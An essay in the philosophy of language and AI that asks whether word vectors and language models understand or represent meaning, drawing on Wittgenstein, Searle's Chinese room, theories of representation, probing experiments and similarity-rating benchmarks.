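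People usually pick a red flower without consulting a chart. Wittgenstein argues that they need not compare the flowers with a remembered image of red either. His example is the order "imagine a red patch". If obeying an order about red always required imagining something red first, a person would have to imagine a red patch before she could imagine a red patch. He allows that people sometimes do need a sample. For example, a painter who has to use Prussian blue may have to look it up on a chart.

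A table of word vectors is a chart with rows of numbers in place of coloured squares. A program calculates with the rows without interpreting them, so the regress stops for the machine, as it does for the man, at something that simply happens. But stopping the regress cannot be enough for understanding. A pianola turns the holes in a paper roll into notes without using a second roll, and hardly anyone would say that it understands music. The regress argument shows that understanding requires something besides stored items, but not which kinds of activity amount to understanding.

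### Understanding as knowledge

An obvious suggestion is that the man knows what "red" means, while the chart knows nothing. Dean Pettit's dissertation, *Understanding Language* (2001), explains why this can look true by definition. Someone understands an expression if and only if she knows what it means. And since "oculist" means eye-doctor, she knows what "oculist" means if and only if she knows that it means eye-doctor. Together, the two claims make understanding a form of propositional knowledge, or knowledge that something is so.

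The British philosopher Michael Dummett made this idea central to the theory of meaning. According to *Knowledge of the meaning-theory*, a chapter on his work, he required a theory of meaning to be a theory of understanding as well. Its clauses must either describe what speakers know or be something we can credit speakers with knowing. A theory that gave the right truth conditions for every English sentence but had no connection with what speakers know would not satisfy him. Lewis, by contrast, wanted to describe languages and their speakers separately.

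Wright (1986) describes a very literal version of the view, for which he refers to Dummett. On this version, speakers implicitly know the theory's axioms (its basic clauses) and derive the meanings of sentences from them in the same way the theory does. This would explain how people understand phrases they have never heard. For example, someone who knew the clauses for "Annette" and "the father of" could work out whom "the father of the father of the father of Annette" refers to.

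Another argument starts from the fact that speech is a rational activity. *Dummett's Notion of Implicit Knowledge* lists this argument from rationality among three that support Dummett's view. A woman says "oculist" rather than "dentist" because of what the words mean, and can tell us so if we ask. People don't sneeze for reasons of this kind. Her choice seems to make sense only if she knows something about the words. Dummett called this knowledge implicit, so she need not be able to state it. A child who had to state it before she could talk would already need a language.

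Boucher and Gold (2002) repeat philosopher Stephen Stich's objection. When we know that something is so, we can normally reflect on it, and we can understand and accept it when somebody states it. But most people have never been aware of the principles in linguists' theories, and some competent speakers could never understand them. Stich was objecting to claims about knowledge of grammar, but theories of meaning are no easier to understand. Many people who understand the word "grunts" could not follow an explanation of a function from name intensions to sentence intensions. If they nevertheless know the theory, they know it in a special sense that needs to be explained.

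Tsai, in *Can, or Should, Dummett Solve the Delivery Problem?*, asks how implicit knowledge of a theory delivers knowledge of what somebody has just said. This is close to the problem with the chart. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge of Language* describes a widely accepted view that speakers have an explicit internal representation of their language's rules and use it when they talk and listen. On that view the chart is inside the speaker's head, but something still has to apply it. A defender could reply that implicit knowledge, unlike a stored text, includes the ability to apply it. This reply avoids the regress only by making understanding partly an ability.

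### Understanding as an ability

In the *Investigations*, Wittgenstein groups "understands" and "knows" with "can" and "is able to". "To understand a language means to be master of a technique", he writes. In one example, A writes down the numbers 1, 5, 11, 19, 29, and B watches until he suddenly says that he can go on. Various things may have happened. B may have been trying out formulas and found that

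$$a_n=n^2+n-1$$

gives all five numbers. He may have noticed that the differences between them are 4, 6, 8 and 10. Or he may just have felt that it was easy and written 41. B could understand the series without any particular one of these, so none of them is the understanding. Having the formula in mind is not sufficient either, because it could occur to someone who had no idea how to use it. What justifies B in saying that he can go on is the circumstances in which the formula occurs to him. They might include his having learned algebra. Hence the advice: "Try not to think of understanding as a 'mental process' at all".

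Understanding also lasts in a different way from mental processes. A pain can go on all day or stop at noon, but it would be odd to ask what time yesterday someone stopped understanding the word "red". A woman who is asleep still understands "red", just as she still has the ability to play chess. If understanding is an ability, we should expect this, because people keep their abilities when they aren't using them.

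Something in the brain presumably makes the ability possible. Wittgenstein considers calling this state the knowledge itself, but objects that we would then need two criteria for it, one for how the apparatus works and one for what it does. A neurologist who found a pattern of connections in everyone who understood "red" could recognise its significance only by first finding out who could use the word. On this account, a word vector could be part of the machinery behind an ability, but it could not be the understanding itself.

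It is hard to say exactly which ability a person has. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) explains the difficulty with a puzzle that the American philosopher Saul Kripke published in 1982. Suppose a woman has only ever added numbers below 57. We ask her for 68 + 57, and she answers 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" she has always meant a different operation, quaddition, and so should have answered 5. Quaddition gives the same result as addition when both numbers are below 57, and 5 in all other cases. The suggestion is absurd, but it is consistent with every sum she had done before.

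We might reply that she was disposed to answer 125 all along. Kripke's sceptic points out that her dispositions are finite too. Some numbers are so long that nobody could add them in a lifetime, and the sceptic can redefine quaddition so that it differs from addition only for those. Dispositions also include mistakes, so what people tend to do does not by itself settle what they ought to do. A boy who always forgets to carry will answer 115, which is a wrong answer to an addition problem rather than a right answer to some other problem.

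Wittgenstein links correctness to shared custom, and remarks that thinking one is obeying a rule is not the same as obeying it. A community's habits are finite too, so it is doubtful that they exclude quaddition any better than one woman's do. But the objection mainly threatens attempts to explain correctness by dispositions. It doesn't refute the more modest claim that understanding "red" consists in being able to use it correctly, whatever makes a use correct. That claim is enough to distinguish the man from his chart.

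### A lucky definition

Pettit went on to argue that the knowledge account is false. Green (2009), in *Language Understanding and Knowledge of Meaning*, retells his main example and replies to it. A traveller in Germany who speaks moderately good German comes across the word "Krankenschwester" and asks an old man on a bench what it means. The old man correctly says "It means nurse", but he is senile, knows no English, and says this to every tourist. The traveller's belief is true only by luck, and most philosophers deny that such a belief is knowledge. They call examples like this Gettier cases, after Edmund Gettier. Yet Pettit thinks that the traveller now understands the word. If a German says "Die Krankenschwester ist nett", he will correctly take her to be saying that the nurse is nice.

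In a second example, lightning strikes an English speaker in a square in Munich and alters his brain so that German makes sense to him. He has learned nothing and has no evidence about what any German word means. According to Pettit, he still understands German.

Green disagrees, and compares words with tools. He imagines winning an unfamiliar gadget in a raffle and, on a pure guess, attaching it to the right place, his bicycle's power meter. At that point he is disposed to use the gadget correctly, but he does not understand its use until he has seen it work over a few rides. Similarly, the traveller comes to understand "Krankenschwester" after a few conversations in which nobody corrects him or looks puzzled. The man in Munich gets his evidence even faster, because what the bystanders say turns out to suit the occasion.

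Pettit can answer that the traveller will behave exactly as he would have if a competent speaker had told him the definition. Green replies with an example of two slips of paper that both read "Attach this to your power meter". The manufacturer put one on the gadget, and the senile man put on the other, as he does with every gadget he finds. A person who follows either slip will do the same thing, but Green thinks only the manufacturer's slip gives that person understanding. This may not persuade a reader who thinks the traveller understands. However, the dispute concerns only a short time after the traveller hears the definition. Both sides can agree that once he has used the word successfully for a week, he understands it and knows what it means.

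Green also argues that knowing a meaning is not enough for understanding, and this seems harder to deny. Suppose a reliable friend tells you that a certain sentence of Hopi, a Native American language, means that some alligators are bigger than most footballs. You now know what the sentence means, but you cannot tell which part of it is about alligators. To understand the sentence, you would have to see how its meaning comes from its words and their arrangement. Even memorising a phrase book that paired every Hopi sentence with its English translation would therefore not be enough to understand Hopi.

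### The Chinese room

Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, asks whether running a program could amount to understanding. He argues against a view he calls strong AI, which holds that a computer with the right program literally understands, and that the program explains how people understand. His main example is the work of Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale, whose programs answered questions about stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, finds it burned to a crisp, and storms out of the restaurant without paying. When asked whether he ate the hamburger, people say that he did not, though that is not in the story. Schank's programs could answer such questions too, using stored information about restaurants.

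Searle then imagines himself alone in a locked room. He reads English but no Chinese, and could not even tell Chinese writing from meaningless squiggles.

1. People outside give him a large batch of Chinese writing.
2. They give him a second batch, with rules in English for matching its symbols to those in the first. The rules identify symbols only by their shapes.
3. They give him a third batch, with more English rules that specify which Chinese symbols to hand back in response to which others.

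The people outside call the first batch a script, the second a story and the third questions. They call the rules a program and what Searle hands back his answers. He becomes so fast, and the rules so good, that his answers are indistinguishable from a native speaker's. He also answers questions about English stories in the normal way, and from outside both sets of answers look equally good. But he understands the English stories and not a word of the Chinese ones. Searle says that a computer running the same program has nothing he lacks, so it does not understand the Chinese stories either.

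The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* states the reasoning in two premises. First, if strong AI is true, there is a program for Chinese that makes any system that runs it understand Chinese. Second, Searle could run that program without coming to understand Chinese. The conclusion is that strong AI is false.

Defenders of the systems reply accept that Searle does not understand Chinese in the room. But they hold that he is only one part of a system that also includes the rule book, the scratch paper and the stores of symbols, and that the whole system understands. Searle replies that he could memorise the rules and the symbols, do all the calculations in his head, and work outdoors. He would then contain the entire system and still have no idea that the story is about a hamburger. If he doesn't understand Chinese, he argues, then neither does the system, because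 everything in the system is in him.

That last step is disputed. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Jack Copeland replied that part of a person may do what the person cannot. For example, modules in the brain may solve the tensor equations needed to catch a cricket ball, even if the person catching it can't. David Cole imagined people asking the room, in Chinese, "How tall are you?" and "What did you have for breakfast?" The answers would not give Searle's height or describe his breakfast. If anyone understands the questions, it must therefore be a distinct mind that the running program creates. On this "virtual mind" reply, Searle's ignorance of Chinese does not show that nobody understands the questions.

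Searle anticipated the idea that one man could contain two subsystems. He says the English one knows that "hamburger" refers to hamburgers, whereas the Chinese one knows only that "squiggle-squiggle" is followed by "squoggle-squoggle". He also objects that the systems reply would attribute minds to too many things. We can describe his stomach as processing information, he argues, but nobody thinks it understands anything.

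His critics are right that something in the room might understand Chinese even if the man does not. But they have only shown that this is possible. To show that something does understand, they would need a reason other than the quality of the answers, because the dispute is about whether good answers are enough.

The example shows only that a person can have a complete set of rules for producing good answers in a language, and follow them perfectly, without understanding the language. Unlike the colour chart on the kitchen table, the rule book has a skilled user, but his skill is in matching shapes. The comparison with a computer is also imperfect, because the man can follow the rules only if he understands the English they are written in, and a computer does not read its program in that sense.

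Searle uses the example to argue that running a program is not enough by itself for understanding. He thinks some machines can understand, since he counts human beings as machines of a kind, which understand because of the causal powers of their brains. He extends the argument to a robot with a camera and arms, because the man inside could receive the camera's signals as more Chinese symbols without knowing where they came from.

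Suppose the man in Searle's room also has a vector for each Chinese word and rules for calculating with the vectors. He could discover that two words' vectors have a cosine of 0.9, and that he can often exchange one word for the other. He would then know something about how Chinese words are related, but still not know that either was a word for food. Searle insists that a computer's understanding is zero, not partial, and would presumably say the same of this man's understanding of Chinese.

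### "Door!"

Sahlgren and Carlsson (2021), in *The Singleton Fallacy*, think that such disputes rest on a false assumption, that understanding is one thing which a system either has or lacks. They ask us to imagine somebody walking towards a door with a heavy load, who looks at you and calls out "door!" You could point at the door and reply "yes, it is". You would have shown that you know what the word refers to, but you would have missed the request. Or you might offer to carry the load, which would be helpful even though it was not what the speaker asked for. From cases like this they distinguish four kinds of understanding:

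- Structural understanding is the ability to use "door" in coherent sentences and to exchange it for similar words.
- Referential understanding is the ability to identify doors, or to picture one.
- Social understanding is the ability to work out what the person with the load wants.
- Performative understanding is the ability to do, or at least attempt, what the words describe.

They illustrate performative understanding with the instruction "perform a backflip and land in a split". Many people could write about this move and recognise it on television, but would not dare to try it.

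Sahlgren and Carlsson hold that a model trained only on text has only structural understanding. A model that also learns from images may be able to match "door" to a picture of a door, which they are willing to call visual understanding. They see no theoretical reason to deny that structural knowledge can be real understanding. They also argue that any single definition of understanding has strange results. If understanding meant recognising what speakers intend, a simple scripted program for booking restaurant tables would understand language better than a model that does nearly as well as people on reading comprehension tests.

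The examples show that people can have one of these abilities without another. It is less clear that each ability deserves the name "understanding" on its own. Searle could agree that the man with the Chinese vectors has structural understanding, but add that this is just a name for knowing how the symbols go together without understanding them. In ordinary speakers the abilities are connected, so a woman who writes a sensible sentence about a door usually knows what she is writing about. The classification is still useful because people who disagree about the word "understanding" can often agree on whether a system can identify doors.

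### Mapping, reliability and representation

Moore (2022), in *Language Models Understand Us, Poorly*, distinguishes views of what counts as understanding. Understanding-as-mapping, which he attributes to Searle, holds that to understand an expression is to connect its form with its meaning. Understanding-as-reliability holds that it is enough to respond as other speakers would expect. Moore defends understanding-as-representation, which requires a hearer to reproduce an internal representation similar enough to the one the speaker intended.

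Moore rejects mapping because he does not believe meanings are separate from how people use words. He thinks understanding requires reliability, but that passing tests of behaviour may not be enough to show understanding. Someone who blurts out the right answer without thinking has not understood the question. He also mentions an extreme case, a look-up table that pairs every possible input with a sensible reply. Nobody could build one, because a vocabulary of 10,000 words gives 10⁴⁰ sequences of ten words, though most of them are nonsense. But if the table existed, it would pass every test of conversation while being only a very long colour chart with a mechanism for reading it.

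Mapping and representation both require more than good behaviour, but they lead to different investigations. Those who believe in mapping ask whether a program has access to meanings at all. On Moore's view, researchers can look inside the program and ask how similar its internal states are to a person's, which is a matter of degree. A thermostat's internal state varies with the temperature, but it is too unlike a person's for the thermostat to understand "cold". Word vectors are internal structures that researchers can compare in this way, so they matter more on this view than on the others.

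It is hard to say how similar the representations must be, and Moore concedes that people's internal representations are hard to measure. Wittgenstein's question about the series of numbers also applies. Even if we found a state that was present whenever people understood "red", we would need a reason to call that state the understanding, rather than something that usually accompanies it or helps to cause it. Before we can compare two representations of "red", we also need to know what makes either of them a representation of anything.

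### Who or what understands "door"?

The table below applies these criteria to the word "door". The parrot has learned only to say the word, and the language model can hold a conversation. No single ability in the table seems necessary for understanding. A blind woman may be unable to identify a door by sight, and Green points out that someone with locked-in syndrome, who cannot speak, can still answer questions in her own thoughts.

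| | Holds information about the word | Uses it sensibly with other words | Identifies doors | Responds to "door!" as a request | Knows what it means |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dictionary | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Vector table | Yes, about the word's contexts | No, though a program can use the table to do so | No | No | No |
| Parrot | Only its sound | No | No | No | No |
| Competent speaker | Yes | Yes | Yes | Usually | Yes, though philosophers dispute whether understanding consists in this |
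| Language model | Yes | Yes | Not if it has only text; with images, it is disputed whether matching pictures to words is enough | It can give a suitable reply; whether it grasps what the speaker wants is disputed | Disputed |

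## When does a stored vector represent something?

Philosophers usually reserve the word "representation" for things that stand for something else and can do so incorrectly. A town map is a representation in this sense, because it could show Mill Lane north of the river when the lane is really south of it. Smoke is a sign of fire but not a representation of it. If a concert audience runs from the smoke of a stage machine, the mistake is the audience's. *Is there a future for AI without representation?* (2025) describes a usage in which information is always true, while a representation may not be.

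The map with the misplaced lane is still a map of the town. A driver can use it to find the station, the school and the hospital, and it will mislead her only when she is looking for Mill Lane. It is flawed but working, in that it has errors but its user still does better with it than without it. If word vectors represent meanings in a flawed but working way, they must be like this map and not like the smoke.

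### Four tests

Philosophers disagree about what turns a structure into a representation, but many of their accounts draw on some of these four requirements:

- Information: the structure carries information about its target.
- Match: relations among the structure's parts match relations in the target.
- Use: some user or process relies on that match.
- Error: the structure can be wrong about the target.

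The information test is the easiest to pass. One thing carries information about another if knowing the first reduces uncertainty about the second. The standard measure is mutual information:

$$I(X;Y)=H(X)-H(X\mid Y)$$

Here $H(X)$ is the uncertainty about $X$, in bits, and $H(X\mid Y)$ is the uncertainty that remains once we know $Y$. Suppose that half the words in a list name animals. Before we look at a word's vector, our uncertainty about whether the word names an animal is 1 bit. If a program that sees only the vectors sorts the words with 90 per cent accuracy, and errs equally often in both directions, at most 0.47 bits remain. So the vectors carry at least 0.53 bits of information about which words name animals. But the measure is symmetrical, as Yetman (2025) points out in *Representation in large language models*. Fire carries as much information about smoke as smoke does about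 fire, yet nobody thinks that fire represents smoke.

A map passes the match test because distances on the paper correspond to distances on the ground. The two relations need not be of the same kind. In a rat's hippocampus, a brain region, each "place cell" is most active in one location, and cells for neighbouring locations tend to be active together. The match is between which cells fire together and which places are close. *Organization and Structure in the Service of Systematicity* (2021) notes that the cells are not laid out in the brain the way the places are in the world.

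Structural matches are easy to find, though. Ten pebbles of different weights can be paired with ten mountains of different heights, from the heaviest and highest down to the lightest and lowest. The order of the weights then matches the order of the heights, but the pebbles do not represent the mountains. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, warns that if a match were enough for representation, practically any structure would represent practically anything.

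The use test excludes the pebbles unless someone uses them, for example to teach a geography lesson. It also explains why place cells are such a popular example. According to several models of how rats plan routes, the brain uses the connections between these cells to work out the shortest way to a goal, so the rat's success depends on the match. Yetman adds that the use must be of the right kind. Soaking up spilled milk with a map of Toronto, for example, does not rely on what the map shows about the streets.

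Williams divides the use test into two questions. The first is whether later processing responds to the relations. The philosopher Nicholas Shea imagines that the neurons in someone's brain differ slightly in colour, and that their hues happen to match some pattern in her surroundings. Nothing in the brain responds to a neuron's hue, so the hues represent nothing. The second question is whether success depends on the relations matching this particular target. Distances between patterns of activity in a frog's brain might by chance match the distances between asteroids in a remote galaxy. Even if the frog's brain responds to the distances between its activity patterns, the asteroids don't affect whether it eats, so the patterns don't represent them.

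The error test requires a standard of correctness, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* describes two influential proposals for where that standard comes from. One is Fred Dretske's, which starts with what he called indication. A ringing doorbell indicates a visitor as long as only visitors ring doorbells. If people started making doorbells out of nuts, squirrels would ring them too, and the ringing would no longer indicate a visitor. Dretske proposed that a state represents what it has the *function* of indicating, and that it has this function because evolution or learning recruited it for that job. A state can fail to perform its function, so it can represent something incorrectly.

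Ruth Millikan looked instead at the "consumers" of a representation. When a beaver slaps the water with its tail, other beavers dive for cover. Diving helped earlier beavers only when danger was nearby, so the splash represents danger, and a splash with no danger is a false alarm. On her account, an unreliable signal can still represent danger if it was right often enough for the beavers to benefit.

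Neither Dretske nor Yetman requires all four tests. A doorbell has no parts whose relations could match anything, so Dretske's account does not need the match test. Yetman leaves out the error test. He describes a map of Toronto that gets the highways right and everything else wrong. A driver who stays on the highways will do as well with this map as with a perfect one, so Yetman doubts that errors in a representation explain failure by themselves. Artiga (2026) is sceptical about the whole idea of representation by matching structure, and argues that it is unclear whether the concept can serve the purposes recent theorists have for it. The four tests together are therefore stricter than many philosophers would require, but they suit word vectors, whose information lies in their positions relative to one another.

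### One table in three settings

Suppose an engineer trains word2vec on a large corpus and saves a table with 300 numbers for each of 10,000 words. These three million numbers stay the same in everything that follows.

In the first setting, the file sits unused on a disk. It carries information about words, and distances between its rows roughly match similarities between the words, but no program or person relies on the match. A map in a locked drawer is also unused, but we still call it a map because somebody drew it to help people find their way. The engineer likewise made the table for a purpose. If a random-number generator had produced the same three million numbers by chance, the file would match the words just as well, but it would represent nothing until somebody used it.

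In the second setting, the table is part of a search engine. When somebody searches for "car insurance", the program averages the vectors of the two words, does the same for each document, and ranks the documents by their cosine similarity to the query. A page that says only "automobile cover" can come near the top. If an engineer swapped the rows for "automobile" and "aubergine", that page would drop and some recipes would rise, so the results depend on where the words' vectors are in the space. The engine can also be wrong. Somebody who searches for ways to treat a cold may get a page about cold weather, which counts as a mistake because she was looking for treatments.

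In the third setting, the table is the first component of a language model. No person reads the rows, but the model's output depends on them. The difficulty is that the later layers might rely on the rows matching, for example, the meanings of the words, the things the words stand for, or merely the patterns in which words occur.

| Test | Unused on a disk | In a search engine | In a language model |
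|---|---|---|---|
| Information | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Match | Roughly | Roughly | Roughly |
| Use | No | Yes, by the program and the people searching | Yes, by later layers, but it is disputed which match they rely on |
| Error | Only relative to the purpose its maker had | Yes, relative to what people are searching for | Yes, relative to a standard set by training, but the standard is disputed |

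The information and match rows are the same in all three settings because they depend only on the numbers and the language. Inspecting the numbers is therefore not enough to tell whether a table of vectors represents anything.

### Derived content and the dictionary

A map represents a town because people make and read maps. Philosophers call this kind of content derived, and contrast it with original content, which does not depend on anyone's interpretation. Most think some of our mental states have original content, since otherwise it would be hard to explain where maps get their content. Dretske and Millikan tried to explain original content without assuming a reader.

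A dictionary is a clear case of derived content. It records meanings, but only for readers who already understand some of the words in it. Mickus gives an example from a Chinese dictionary in *Dictionaries and Semantic Grounding*. The words 土星 (Saturn), 火星 (Mars) and 金星 (Venus) all end in 星, which means a star or other celestial body, and their definitions all start with 行星名 ("name of a planet"). A reader who knows no Chinese could learn this pattern as a rule but would have no idea why 流星 (shooting star) breaks it, while a Chinese reader would see the reason at once from the same page.

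Derived content is still content. A dictionary that defines "oculist" as a dentist is wrong even when no one is reading it. The search engine's table of vectors has content of this kind. People built the engine to find pages about the things they ask for, and its rankings are right or wrong by that standard. Saying that the table represents which words are alike in meaning claims no more for it than we already accept about a thesaurus.

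It is less clear whether the vectors inside a language model have only derived content. *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025) treats the text that a model produces as data that becomes meaningful only when somebody interprets it. Even if that is right about the text, it leaves open what the model's internal states represent, since nobody normally interprets those. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) points out that language models did not evolve, so they lack the biological history that Dretske and Millikan appealed to. But it also holds that a representation's function depends partly on the downstream systems that use it, and a language model has such systems. Whether training can replace evolution as a source of original content depends on what the training rewards.

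### "A dog has four legs"

Some critics think we fool ourselves when we find meaning in stored relations. Cyc, a project of the computer scientist Doug Lenat, holds more than a million machine-readable facts, such as "a dog has four legs". When we read this sentence, we think of a furry animal, while the program has a link between two entries. The critics say we supply the meaning from our own experience of dogs and then credit the machine with it. They could make the same complaint about lists of nearest neighbours, such as "Sunnydale" for "Hogwarts".

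We can check this by replacing every word in the database with a code number, so that "dog" becomes 417 and "leg" becomes 88. All the links remain, and the program can draw the same conclusions, but a reader no longer sees anything about dogs. So the critics are right that our impression of meaning came from us and is no evidence that the program understands anything.

But the database could still represent something. A bus timetable in Chinese understands nothing about buses, and it is only marks to someone who cannot read it. It still represents the times of the buses, and it is wrong if it gives 8.15 for a bus that leaves at 8.05. *Are language models rational?* (2024) distinguishes between our learning about the world by using a model and the model itself knowing about the world. We can learn when the bus leaves from a timetable that knows nothing, and we can likewise learn from Cyc that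 dogs have four legs.

Theories like Dretske's and Millikan's explain how a frog's brain could represent a fly, though the frog need not understand any words. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that such accounts are not usually theories of how we understand meanings. So the charge shows that a table used only by human readers has derived content and no understanding, like the timetable.

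The objection that a vector has meaning only because we read its label has less force against the vectors in a language model. The later layers receive only numbers, not the English spelling, and would produce the same results if the engineers had labelled the rows 417 and 88. If their use of the vectors gives the vectors any content, that content cannot come from our habit of reading "dog" as a word for dogs. Critics can still ask what connects row 417 with dogs rather than cats, which is the grounding problem.

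### Is a vector only evidence of meaning?

A more serious objection is that a vector represents a word's distribution rather than its meaning. On the weak reading of the distributional hypothesis, the distribution is only evidence of the meaning, so calling the vector a representation of meaning is like calling a record of smoke a record of fire.

Titus (2024), in *Does ChatGPT have semantic understanding?*, develops this objection, using word2vec as one of her main examples. She agrees that word vectors carry information about meaning. The step from "Switzerland" to "Swiss", for example, is similar to the step from "Cambodia" to "Cambodian", so a program can use the first pair to complete the second. But she distinguishes carrying such information from functioning to carry it. Under her Functioning Criterion, a system has semantic understanding only if the meanings of its states help to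 causally explain how it works and what it does. She argues that word2vec fails this criterion because the two pairs of words have similar positions in text, which explains the result without any mention of nationality.

Titus takes her harder case from the psychologist Sudeep Bhatia. In a well-known experiment, people read about Linda, who is single, outspoken and very bright, studied philosophy and cared about social justice. Most people judge Linda more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. This is impossible, since every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Bhatia averaged the word vectors for the description and compared the result with the vectors for the two answers. In all three kinds of vector table he tried, "feminist bank teller" was closer to the description. He suggested that something like word vectors might underlie the human judgment. Titus replies that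 words like those in the description tend to occur near "feminist". A program can therefore repeat the human mistake without being sensitive to what it is to be a feminist.

Titus calls her general explanation the Statistical Hypothesis. People use words meaningfully, so patterns in their text correlate with what the words mean, and a program that tracks only the patterns will seem to track the meanings. She prefers this explanation because it is simpler. Both sides agree that the programs track word statistics, so anyone who thinks they also track meaning has to show that the statistics are not enough.

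A defender of the strong reading of the distributional hypothesis could answer that a word's distribution *is* its meaning, so there is nothing further to track. Titus thinks this would make us badly wrong about ourselves. We notice that tables and chairs tend to occur together, not just that the words "table" and "chair" do. If responding to patterns of words were all there was to semantic understanding, our apparent sensitivity to the objects themselves would be an illusion. This seems a good reason to reject the answer.

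On a better account, what a structure represents depends on what it is used for as well as what it responds to. A smoke alarm responds only to particles in the air, but people install it to warn them of fires. When burnt toast sets it off, we call it a false alarm even though there is smoke. If the alarm represented only smoke, it would be correct.

Dretske found the same problem in nature. Some marine bacteria contain tiny magnets, which pull them towards magnetic north and so down into mud with little oxygen, where they thrive. A bar magnet held above them can draw them up to their deaths. If the function of their internal magnets is to indicate mud with little oxygen, the magnets have misrepresented where it is, but if their function is to indicate the direction of the local magnetic field, they have worked perfectly. Dretske thought that their function alone did not settle which description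 was right. Millikan would ask what the bacteria need to benefit, as she does with the frog, which gets no nourishment from the light that a fly reflects into its eye. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy questions whether this fully solves the problem, because the frog could not catch the fly without the light either.

It is easier to decide what word vectors represent when they are used in a search engine, because we know what people want from it. Suppose again that "oculist" and "eye-doctor" have rather different vectors, because doctors write one and patients the other. The table is correct as a record of distribution. But a patient who searches for "eye-doctor" misses a useful page about oculists, so for her purposes the table is wrong about which words are alike in meaning. Titus could accept this, since she allows that researchers can use vectors as proxies for word meaning. She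 concludes that the system itself does not understand, which is compatible with the vectors having derived content, that is, content that comes from people's use of them.

A language model trained only to predict text gives her a stronger case. Williams imagines that Poland moves its capital from Warsaw to Kraków and few people hear about it for a while. A model that continues "The capital of Poland is" with "Warsaw" is now wrong about Poland but still right about what people write, which is all its training rewarded. If training sets the standard of correctness, the model has made no mistake.

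Williams thinks further training can change the standard. When people rate a model's answers for honesty and helpfulness, an answer can get a lower rating because it is false, not just because it is improbable. Titus is not convinced. She points out that InstructGPT, a 2022 OpenAI model that received such training, scored about twice as well as its predecessor on a test of truthfulness, but that nearly all of the gain came from evasive answers such as "I have no comment". This is a fair point about one early model, but newer models may differ. Even if they give better answers, that alone would not refute her, because her argument is about how a system produces its answers.

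Even a model that only predicts text might represent more than text. To continue an essay by someone who is bad at geography, a model could start from the correct capitals and then introduce plausible mistakes. It would then be using a match with the real world to predict words. It could also go straight from country names to the words that usually follow them. Williams suggests an experiment to distinguish these two methods. The facts and the word statistics sometimes diverge. For example, "Australia" may occur more often with "Sydney" than with "Canberra", the actual capital. Researchers could shift a model's internal vectors to match either the facts or the word statistics more closely, and see which shift improves its predictions more.

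### Information present and information used

Researchers often use a probe, a small classifier trained on a model's internal vectors, to find out what information the vectors carry. To test for parts of speech, for example, they collect the vectors for many words, label each one "noun", "verb" and so on, and train the probe to predict the labels. They then test it on vectors that were not used in training, and if it predicts their labels well, the vectors carry information about parts of speech.

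A probe's success does not show that a model uses the information the probe finds. Given a table of word vectors stored on a disk, a probe could learn to pick out the animal words with 90 per cent accuracy, even while nothing is using the table. If the table were copied into a language model, the probe's score would be the same whether or not the later layers used the difference between animals and other things.

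A powerful probe may also succeed partly by learning the task itself instead of interpreting the model's representation, a concern raised in *Designing and Interpreting Probes*. Researchers therefore prefer small, simple probes. Yetman compares this to a scavenger hunt. If a clever friend can follow the clues, you may not be able to, but if a child can, you probably can too. Even then, a simple probe's success suggests only that the model can use the information, not that it does.

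A probe may detect something other than what the researchers were looking for. Yetman describes work by Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann, who trained probes to tell true statements from false ones using a language model's internal vectors. The probes did well at first, but some did worse than chance on negated versions of the statements. They had probably been detecting some feature that correlated with truth in the original examples.

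To show that a model uses the information in a vector, researchers have to change the vector and see whether the model's output changes. Harding's *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* sets out what such an experiment needs. Suppose a model has to fill the gap in "The man with the children ___ at us", and correctly prefers "waves" to "wave". To test whether it uses information about which nouns are singular, we alter its internal vectors until no plausible probe can recover that information, and leave everything else in them unchanged. If the model now finds "wave" and "waves" about equally likely, it was using the information. Leaving everything else unchanged is hard, because the same numbers also carry information about the sentence's grammar, and damaging that could affect the answer too.

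*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) treats whether a model forms a representation and whether it uses that representation as separate questions that need separate evidence. *Falsehood and Impossibility Are Different Directions in an AI's Representation of Language* (2026) reports that a model's internal vectors carry information about whether a statement is coherent, and that this information predicts the model's own verdicts. But it does not conclude that the model has a concept of impossibility, partly because that would require evidence that the information helps cause the verdicts.

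Some experiments change the vectors. Williams discusses one by Chen and colleagues, who used probes to find directions in two models' internal vectors that corresponded to latitude and longitude. When they moved a city's vector away from its true location, the models became much worse at naming the city's country. This is evidence that the models used something about those directions. But the researchers did not compare this effect with the effect of disturbing patterns in which place names occur together, so the experiment cannot show whether the models relied on the vectors' match with actual geography or with the way people write about it.

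## What do word vectors capture about meaning?

Experiments can test how much information about meaning word vectors carry and how well the distances between them match similarities between words. Most of these experiments use human judgments as the standard. Researchers ask people which words are alike or which animals are dangerous, then compare their answers with results computed from the vectors. Agreement between the two leaves open what the vectors are about, if they are about anything.

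### Similarity ratings

The oldest kind of test starts from a list of word pairs. People rate each pair on a scale, the researchers average the ratings, and a program computes the cosine for each pair. A rating of 7 out of 10 and a cosine of 0.7 are not on the same scale, so the researchers compare only the two orderings, from the most alike pair to the least. The usual measure is Spearman's rank correlation:

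$$\rho = 1-\frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

Here $n$ is the number of pairs and $d_i$ is the difference between the two ranks of pair $i$ (the formula assumes no ties). The result is 1 if the two orders are the same, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and about 0 if they are unrelated.

It matters what the raters are rating. A cup and a mug are similar, because they are nearly the same kind of thing. A cup and coffee are related, because one goes into the other, but they are hardly similar. Some invented figures show the effect:

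| Pair | Similarity rating | Relatedness rating | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| cup–mug | 9 | 9 | 0.60 |
| cup–coffee | 1 | 8 | 0.55 |
| cup–spoon | 3 | 7 | 0.50 |
| cup–bowl | 6 | 6 | 0.45 |
| cup–lawyer | 0 | 0 | 0.05 |

The cosines put the pairs in the same order as the relatedness ratings, so $\rho$ is 1. Compared with the similarity ratings, the cosines rank "coffee" two places too high and "bowl" two places too low. The squared rank differences add up to 8, so $\rho$ is 1 − 48/120, or 0.6.

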